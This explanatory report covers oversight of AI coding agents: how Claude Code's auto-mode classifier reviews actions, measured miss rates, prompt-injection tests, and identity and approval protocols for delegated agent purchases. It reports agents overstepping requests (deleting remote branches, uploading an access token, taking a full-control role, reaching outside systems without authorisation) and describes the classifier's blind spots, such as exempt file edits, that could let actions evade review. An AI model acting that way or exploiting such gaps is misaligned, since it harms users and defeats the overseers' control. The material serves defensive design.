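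That division has since largely disappeared. According to Anthropic's later documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. So do runs that a script launches without a person present, unless the script selects another mode. Users can switch modes during a session, and administrators can disable auto mode.

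### How auto mode reviews an action

In the March design, a call and its result pass through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules, but sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without further review. Anthropic's reason for exempting the edits is that programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions.
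3. Other calls go to the classifier, a language model with instructions for deciding whether to block an action. Its first check produces a single yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first check flags the call, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls never need this slower check.
5. If the second check also finds against the call, Claude Code blocks it and returns the reason, with an instruction to find a safer method and not work around the block.
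6. If the call runs, a separate probe scans the result for injected instructions. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the result.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to treat a dangerous action as safe. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions would appear. If instructions in a web page cause the agent to try to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can still compare the proposed transfer with the user's request.

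Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Supplying only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, though, if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

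The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use untrusted code or services, bypass review, or affect other people's work. By default it trusted only the repository the user was working in, but a company could add its own servers and storage. The classifier interprets rules written in ordinary prose, whereas Cedar and NOMOS's gate evaluate formal conditions.

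The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic now divides the blocking rules into hard and soft rules. A hard rule, such as the one against sending private data outside, applies whatever the user has said. A soft rule doesn't apply if the user directly and specifically described the action. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

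When a main agent delegates a task to a subagent, a classifier that monitors only the subagent would treat the task as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness when they connected several CaMeL agents. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and its full history when it finishes. If the final review reveals a problem, auto mode warns the main agent rather than blocking.

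After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. In March, a run without a user ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent continues working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

### Error rates in Anthropic's March tests

Anthropic used its own data to measure the classifier's false alarms (harmless actions it blocks) and misses (dangerous actions it allows).

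| Test set | Size and origin | Error after the first check | Error after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Overeager actions | 52 real actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Data theft | 1,000 synthetic attempts, many of them disguised | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

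The second check removes most false alarms, but it can only add misses, because it reviews only calls that the first check has flagged.

An "overeager" agent tries to help but exceeds what the user would approve. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared repository), and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it rests on a small set. Nine misses out of 52 would give 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed.

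In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

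The rates can be hard to interpret without knowing how often dangerous calls occur. As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous, and the classifier has a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate:

- harmless calls blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- dangerous calls missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- dangerous calls blocked: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

The classifier would block about 48 calls, of which 8.3, or 17%, would be dangerous. If one of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would still raise about 40 false alarms, and around 2% of its blocks would be correct. The number of dangerous calls is invented, since Anthropic has not published a rate for ordinary use.

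Even at a low rate, false alarms also add up over a session. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include at least one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure, so Gusto would need to examine the blocks to know how many prevented harm.

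### Anthropic's August study

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with people answering approval prompts. It was testing its own product, although a research vendor recruited the participants and recorded their answers.

The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. The classifier then judged the same commands.

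Anthropic's figures confirm the widely repeated result. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Its head-to-head figures also make it possible to work out how often both succeeded or failed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

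The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding a person like them as a second reviewer would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point, assuming that person behaved as the testers did.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the command's timing at random, and testers who approved prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

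The result is too large to dismiss as chance, but it applies to a narrow question. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands or explain how it chose them. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study did not test the harder case in which a command is acceptable for one target but not for another. The study also does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything.

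The August study also didn't include people whose main job was to review each command. It measured how testers behaved while they were concentrating on something else, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Anthropic's other evidence

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

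Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether the user had unsaved changes in it. The original design gave the classifier only a narrow part of the session, which evidently left out some useful facts.

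Another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had little left to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, which made them easier to resist than the adaptive attacks that defeated 12 published defences in 2025.

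The same evaluation is more informative about automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode. Review therefore prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against this more vulnerable model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

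### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the April version of auto mode on requests with unclear limits. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied how specific the request was, how many targets it covered and how serious a mistake would be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated environments with simulated commands.

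In one task, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel the user's job, but not someone else's job with the same ticket number. In every scenario, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. A language model judged whether each of the agent's 253 changes stayed within those limits. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled changes.

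| | Unauthorised changes missed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 changes the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The overall miss rate is higher partly because 93 changes, or 36.8%, never reached the classifier. Auto mode exempts ordinary edits to project files, but some projects keep the state of a running system in such files. An edit can then have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have reviewed. In the test, the agent used the tool it had available and was not trying to evade review. Version control is less of a safeguard here, because a person may discover the edit only after it has affected the system.

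That gap explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the classifier missed 70.3% even of the changes it reviewed. Anthropic's set came from mistakes made in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side. A command to cancel one job looks routine unless the reviewer knows who owns the job, and the classifier didn't receive the tool results that would have shown this. Ji and colleagues say their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. For the same reason, the 81% miss rate doesn't contradict auto mode's 89% block rate for clearly dangerous commands in August.

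The classifier was stricter where mistakes would be more serious, but it wasn't much better at telling authorised targets from unauthorised ones. On the low-risk versions of the tasks, it blocked 9.2% of authorised changes, and auto mode missed 88.1% of unauthorised ones. On the high-risk versions, it blocked 34.8% of authorised changes, and auto mode still missed 74.7% of unauthorised ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

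These results come from one run of each prompt, with one model and simulated systems. Anthropic has since changed the classifier and the information it receives, so the figures may not describe the current version. The documentation still includes the exemption for most edits to project files.

### Can a model's judgement authorise an action?

The case for accepting the model's judgement is that the classifier works from what the user has already decided. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program expects it to take steps the request doesn't list, and the classifier judges whether a proposed step falls within that request. People interpret their managers' instructions in much the same way. Auto mode is also meant to treat choices the agent made for itself as unauthorised until the user approves them. At Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and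 Claude chose a role with full control over the account. Auto mode blocked the call because the role exceeded the request. An access check might have allowed the call if the engineer had the right to grant that role.

The prompts that automated review replaces may also provide less authorisation than they appear to. In the August study, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, and it seems unlikely that all of them considered the decision. When a user approves by reflex, the record shows consent even though the user hasn't judged the action. A classifier that blocks most dangerous commands could therefore match users' wishes more closely than their own approvals do.

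The case against automated review is that predicting what someone would approve is different from getting their approval. In Anthropic's analysis of the March misses, the classifier often found words that resembled consent and applied them to an action the user hadn't considered. No improvement in accuracy would entirely remove this problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". A person can also find out who owns a job, ask a colleague or answer for the decision afterwards. A Gusto engineer who uses auto mode told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

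If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. However, it rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the instruction may be lost when a long session is shortened to fit the model's context. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee.

The user may also lack the authority to approve the action. In OpenAI's invoice example, an employee could explicitly ask an agent to renew the document-signing subscription. That would be strong evidence of what the employee wanted, but not that the company had allowed them to sign a contract. If only a soft rule applied, the specific request could clear the block. The company would need a deny rule, or a check in the payment system, to enforce its limit.

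Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review for sensitive operations. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic told an outside researcher who had bypassed the classifier that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and that the real security boundary is isolation with egress control.

Relying on the classifier is easiest to justify for routine work that a programmer can reverse, within limits that other software enforces. A wrong approval then means some repair work, and a person reading hundreds of prompts would probably not do better. Relying on it is much harder to justify for publishing confidential data or changing a production system, where one wrong approval may be irreversible and the organisation may need a named person to make the decision.

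Some of Anthropic's customers already divide their work this way. The engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when Claude is working on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval before Claude sends a code review to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

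A team can keep this kind of checkpoint without changing modes by writing an ask rule. If the rule covers code pushes, Claude Code prompts the user whenever a command matches it, even in auto mode. If the classifier blocks an action under a soft rule, the user can approve it in the conversation, but must name the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action.

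## Delegated authority and approval of a single transaction

When a user approves an action in Claude Code, the approval and the action stay within one program. But an agent that orders goods from another company sends its request to a service with no access to the conversation. Before accepting the order, that service needs to establish which agent sent it, who the agent is acting for, what limits that person or organisation set, and whether a person approved this particular order.

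Many services can't tell when an agent has sent a request. An agent often signs in with the customer's password and one-time code, so the website records an ordinary human login. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) calls this impersonation, not delegation, because if an order goes wrong, the logs will show the customer as the one who placed it. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI. Some companies block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October.

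Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* gives a hypothetical purchase in which all four facts matter. A procurement employee approves an agent's order for replacement machinery after seeing the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping destination. Suppose the employee approved four pumps at $1,900 each for delivery to Dayton, with a maximum price of $10,000, and the revised spreadsheet lists five pumps for delivery to Reno.

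### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. For the pump order, it would work like this:

1. The agent's harness sends the employee's browser to the supplier's authorisation server, the software that issues access tokens. The request lists the kinds of access the agent wants, called scopes, such as `orders:write`.
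2. The employee signs in on the supplier's own page and agrees to the scopes.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the harness exchanges for an access token.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request. The supplier's ordering service checks that the token is genuine and current and has the right scope, then processes the order.

The token can identify both the employee and the agent, and the employee can withdraw it without changing a password. But its scope specifies little about any one order. With a 90-day token for `orders:write`, the agent can order four pumps today and 400 next month, sent to any address. The employee agreed to the scope before either order existed, so the token is not evidence that they approved either one.

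A long-lived token is also dangerous if it leaks. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. It adds that moving to a modern protocol doesn't automatically narrow access. It also warns that an agent with broad access may pursue its goal in unexpected ways that, for example, delete an entire dataset. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

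### NIST's concept paper and the Internet-Drafts

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked companies how identity standards should apply to agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), contains questions and candidate standards but no recommendations. Several of the questions bear directly on the pump order:

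- Should an agent's identity last for one task or stay fixed?
- How can an organisation give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it?
- How should a system connect the agent's identity with that of the person who approves its actions?
- When an agent combines data from several sources, how can a system decide whether the user may see the result?
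- How can a log link an action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it?

The paper initially covered agents working inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the pump supplier faces. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the NCCoE received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, and decided early on to widen the scope to include consumer agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that the larger group favoured adapting them. He said NIST would begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who had delegated authority to them.

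NIST has published a summary of the responses and used the comments to draw up ten design tenets, released on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A system should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to build examples in its laboratories and publish a practice guide. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, currently lists the status as "Soliciting Comments", with no closing date. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

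Engineers are submitting proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (draft-klrc-aiagent-auth) treats an agent as a workload, a running piece of software with its own cryptographic identity. It applies OAuth and existing work on workload identity instead of defining a new protocol. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also relies on existing OAuth mechanisms, while *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol for agents' access to services.

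These are individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit one, and publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it. Another draft, *PACT* (2026), carries the usual notice that people should cite Internet-Drafts only as "work in progress". A company that builds on one has to expect the proposal to change or expire.

### The pump order with RAR, CIBA and DPoP

Several finished extensions to OAuth already provide more than a scope does. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let the harness describe the access it wants as structured data:

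```
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "supplier": "Northway Pumps",
  "quantity": 4,
  "max_total_usd": 10000,
  "ship_to": "Dayton"
}
```

The authorisation server can show these details to the employee and attach them to the token. The ordering service can then refuse an order for five pumps or for delivery to Reno. But if the request contained only the supplier and the maximum price, the revised order would pass, because five pumps cost $9,500. RAR makes precise limits possible, but someone has to choose the fields, and the supplier's software has to enforce them.

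Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) obtains the employee's approval on another device. The harness sends the request to the authorisation server, which notifies the employee's phone. The employee authenticates there and approves or refuses, and the server issues a token only after approval. The agent can wait for the decision. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends the customer a request with the airline, times and total to approve the next morning. Using a separate device prevents the agent from approving the request for the user, provided that it has no control over the phone.

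Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token much less useful. The harness holds a private key, and the token works only with that key. For each request, the harness signs a short proof containing the URL, the type of request, the time and a unique number. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the quantity and address. The real agent could therefore send the revised order with a valid token and a valid proof.

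### Approving the transaction as displayed

The supplier can receive a valid identity, an unexpired token and a genuine approval, and still process an order that the employee never saw:

| | Order the employee approved | Order after the spreadsheet changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northway Pumps | Northway Pumps |
| Quantity | 4 | 5 |
| Total | $7,600 | $9,500 |
| Destination | Dayton | Reno |
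| Within the $10,000 maximum | Yes | Yes |

Tsipursky proposes binding the approval to the transaction as displayed and comparing that transaction with the one the system is about to execute. If the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions have changed materially, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

One way to do this is with a cryptographic hash, a function *H* that turns a set of terms into a short fingerprint. Finding two different sets of terms with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Let *T* be the terms on the employee's screen, and *T*′ the terms in the order that reaches the supplier. The employee's device signs *H*(*T*) with an expiry time, and the supplier accepts the order only if

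*H*(*T*′) = *H*(*T*),

the approval has not expired, and no earlier order has used it. Changing four pumps to five changes the fingerprint, so the signed approval no longer matches. OBPE, Redpanda's policy gate, is designed to achieve the same result inside one organisation by storing the proposed call and releasing it unchanged after approval.

The hash protects only what the software put into *T*. If the phone displays "Continue with agent action?" but signs the full order, the two hashes will match even though the employee never saw the address. Tsipursky therefore wants the screen to show the recipient, the exact change, the money or data at stake and the consequences. The employee should also be able to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.

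Exact matching can also be too strict, since a one-cent tax correction would cancel the approval. The company could allow small differences in the total while requiring an exact match for the address and the bank account. It would have to set those tolerances before the purchase, because an agent that could decide whether a change was material could accept the change to Reno. The company would also have to decide when an approval expires. Tsipursky suggests that permission for a narrow action might last five minutes, and that approval of one payment should never cover a later payment in the same login session.

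### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", on 6 October 2026 and published draft 0.1 three days later. The project's official site describes it as a way for companies to give agents limited access, instead of either blocking them or giving them full access to a customer's account. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, let an agent see reservations once the user has signed in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

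poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, sets out a visit under draft 0.1:

1. The agent fetches a file called `poppy.json` from the company's website, which lists the sign-in methods and the routes for getting things done.
2. It starts as a guest, which is enough to check stock or ask about returns.
3. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in through OAuth, either on the company's page or with credentials already set up with the agent.
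4. The customer grants read-only or write access.

The company can verify the agent's identity, and the session works only with that agent's cryptographic key. The draft therefore deals with two of the supplier's needs, knowing which agent is acting and for whom, much better than a shared password does. But its limits are so coarse that write access would cover both versions of the pump order. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists limits on specific actions and payments among possible later additions.

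Other developers have started to fill this gap. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software from the company Datalayer that implements draft 0.1 and an "Operations extension". The company proposes a consequential action as a numbered revision, and the person approves that exact revision. A change from four pumps to five would create a new revision, which the earlier approval wouldn't cover. Help Net Security describes Descope's product Envoy, which supports the protocol and adds RAR limits and CIBA approvals that aren't part of the draft.

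PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that version 1.0 of the protocol was out by 18 November, with more than 100 design partners. According to Sierra, every Shopify store automatically publishes a Poppy file, and Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But when the forum checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, it found files for version 0.4, which agents that support only version 1.0 can't use because the two versions are incompatible. Signed approvals and payments bound to an approval are still planned, so version 1.0 does not yet give a business a signed record that the user approved a particular order.

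### Proof of a live person and signed payment mandates

The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) mainly concerns who approved an action. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, told Biometric Update that a passkey or password alone doesn't show whether the person or the agent authorised something. HAPS therefore ties approval of a specific action to evidence that an agent can't supply, such as a live face. iProov open-sourced HAPS software around the time of the Authenticate 2026 conference, and Tsipursky still describes the specification as emerging.

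iProov sells face verification, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. A simpler physical check can provide some of the same protection. Tempo's *Human authorization in agentic workflows* describes a company's internal system in which an employee usually approves a change or deployment by tapping a laptop's fingerprint sensor. Each approval applies to one specific request, and software that has only stolen a token can't give it.

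Payment mandates focus more on what the person approved. Google introduced them in its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. In that first version, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate containing the exact items and price. A buyer who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets limits on the agent's purchases. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and payment network that an agent took part. In the pump example, a cart mandate for four pumps to Dayton wouldn't match the revised order, but an intent mandate for pumps costing up to $10,000 from this supplier could permit it.

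Proof, another identity company, launched a related protocol, x401, in October 2026. The announcement in PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, says the person reviews the terms in a wallet on their own device, and the wallet signs them. The agent carries the request but can't sign it. If the agent changes the amount or recipient, the signature is no longer valid. The business can also verify the person's legal identity.

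HAPS and payment mandates solve different problems, and a system could use both. A mandate's signature lets the supplier detect a changed address, but it shows only that someone used the buyer's key. A live-face check is better evidence that the buyer was present, but it doesn't protect against a changed address unless the system also binds the approval to the order's terms.

### Delegation through several agents

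Suppose the procurement agent asks a second agent to arrange delivery. If it passes on its own token, the shipping agent can also place orders, and the supplier can't tell the two agents apart. OAuth Token Exchange lets the procurement agent trade its token for another one, intended for the delivery service and limited to this shipment. The new token can identify the employee as the person represented and the shipping agent as the current actor, with the procurement agent recorded as an earlier one. Each agent's permissions should then fit within those of whoever delegated to it:

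*P*(shipping agent) ⊆ *P*(procurement agent) ⊆ *P*(employee)

Token Exchange permits this narrowing, but whether it is required depends on the issuing server's policy. Kumar's draft includes narrowing in its OAuth profile for agents. Transaction Tokens, another specification in development, would carry details of the original authorisation along the chain of calls so that each service could check them. AgentCap's capability tokens apply similar limits within one system, but when a chain crosses several companies, every issuer and service must interpret the limits the same way.

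A chain of tokens also doesn't show where the new address came from. If an attacker wrote "Reno" into the spreadsheet and the procurement agent put it in the delivery request, the shipping agent would receive a hostile instruction from an authorised source, as happened with the connected CaMeL agents.

Long chains make revocation harder. If the employee cancels the procurement agent's access, the authorisation server stops issuing it new tokens, but services that verify tokens without contacting the server may accept existing ones until they expire. For a token with a ten-minute lifetime, that could take up to ten minutes. Tokens already exchanged for the shipping agent may also remain valid, because cancelling the original doesn't automatically cancel them. The company has to record the whole chain and cancel each token, though this doesn't reverse shipments of pumps that have already left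 the warehouse.

### Consent exhaustion

Each lapsed approval leads to another request, so stricter binding can produce more prompts. Forrest says some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. If 100 agents each asked for five approvals a day, and a person spent 30 seconds reading each request, that would take more than four hours a day. People would probably start approving by reflex, as many did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Code.

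NIST's August post compares this with a known attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. NIST also points to a risk in MCP's elicitation feature, which lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation warns developers not to use the feature for sensitive information.

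Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends asking for approval only where human judgement would change the outcome, and giving reviewers enough context and a fixed time to decide. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions at the start. For the pumps, a plan could let the agent compare prices and check stock without asking, and require a new decision only for the final order or a change of address. The company would not have evidence of approval for each small step, but the employee would be more likely to read the request that commits the company's money.

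### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone signed particular terms with a particular private key, and that the terms have not changed since. If the system also checked for a live face, the supplier has good evidence that the right person was present. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, which promotes CIBA, presents confirmation by the user as a way of keeping human judgement in high-stakes decisions. But a signature is not evidence that the person used their judgement. They may not have noticed that Dayton had become Reno, or assumed that someone else had checked it.

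Tsipursky proposes testing this in a simulation where an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly alters an important term. The company measures whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the original approval, whether the executed order matches the approved version, and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened. A cryptographic check can make the cancellation and the match reliable. Whether employees notice the change depends on the screen, their workload, and how many requests they have already seen that day.

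The employee can also read the terms carefully and still approve the wrong ones. If an attacker changed the delivery address in the spreadsheet and the agent correctly asked for a new approval, the employee might reasonably assume that a colleague had made the change. The signature on the new order would be valid, and the pumps would go to the attacker.

The law on who then bears the loss is unsettled. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, says protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Established law covers delegation, but it developed for human representatives such as estate agents. A signed record would help a court or a bank establish what the employee approved, but whether the employee had authority to approve it depends on the company's own rules.

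## OpenAI's enterprise guide and the management of production changes

Most companies already have rules about who may sign a contract, write to a customer or alter a live system. OpenAI's August guide for security officers, the source of the invoice example, explains how to apply such rules to every agent a company runs. Much of its advice resembles change management, which engineers use to control changes to production systems, the ones customers and staff depend on.

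### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI suggests assessing each agent with three measures:

- The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: the systems and data it can get into, what it can do with them, and where it can connect.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the company has enforced its controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about on its own, without an independent decision by someone or something else.

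OpenAI's agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies shows how the measures differ. Suppose its credential opens 40,000 cases:

| Controls | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All cases, email, the web | Disclosure of every case | The agent sends the cases to an outsider |
| A person approves each email | All cases, the web, email after approval | Disclosure of every case through the web | The agent puts case data in a web request |
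| The same approval, one case at a time, no web access | One case, email after approval | Disclosure of one case if the approver misses an error | The agent reads one case and writes a draft |

Approving emails makes little difference while the agent can still reach the web. Limiting the agent to one case reduces the harm from any later mistake, including one by the approver. The last row also shows that a company needs both of the last two measures, because a disclosure can still happen even when the agent can't complete it alone.

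OpenAI gives no formula for these measures, so a company can use them to compare its own agents but not to calculate a score. The maximum completed effect also depends on what the company counts as an independent decision. If it counts a second model's approval, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the effect appears smaller than if it counts only people and fixed rules. OpenAI treats a reviewing model as an advisory check that can point out ambiguity and recommend escalation, but says it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically.

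### Layers of control and egress

No single control can establish that an action is safe, so OpenAI recommends five layers. The right-hand column applies them to the customer-case agent:

| Layer | Purpose | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model and orchestration | Guide planning and ask for help | An instruction to refer legal complaints to a person |
| Agent and tools | Compare a proposed action with the task | A policy gate that refuses to open other customers' cases |
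| Resource and destination | Enforce limits near the affected system or data | An email service that holds each message for approval |
| Runtime and network | Restrict where programs run and connect | A network that reaches only the case system and the model provider |
| Detection and response | Find unsafe activity and allow people to intervene | An alert when the agent opens unusually many cases |

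OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, because an agent can often reach the same effect by several routes. For example, the payment service should enforce the payment limit, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. A payment limit in the agent's harness covers only payments that pass through that harness, while the same limit in the payment service also covers payments made by a shell script, another agent or a thief with a stolen token.

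However, the payment service usually can't tell which task a payment belongs to, so the company also needs a policy gate closer to the agent.

Egress control applies the same advice to data. A firewall or proxy checks the destination of every outgoing connection against an approved list and blocks any that is not on it. This covers every program, including tools that bypass a monitor such as FORGE. OpenAI warns that an agent with a shell and unrestricted network access can get around higher-level controls. It therefore considers permission to analyse customer records incomplete unless the runtime also limits where the data can go. OpenAI acknowledged in a separate August report that its own agents had reached outside systems without authorisation during tests in 2026.

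An agent can still send the wrong data to an approved destination. If a coding agent is allowed to connect to a public code-hosting site, the firewall will let it upload source code there, including code that belongs in a private repository. The company then needs to check what the agent sends or narrow its access to the site.

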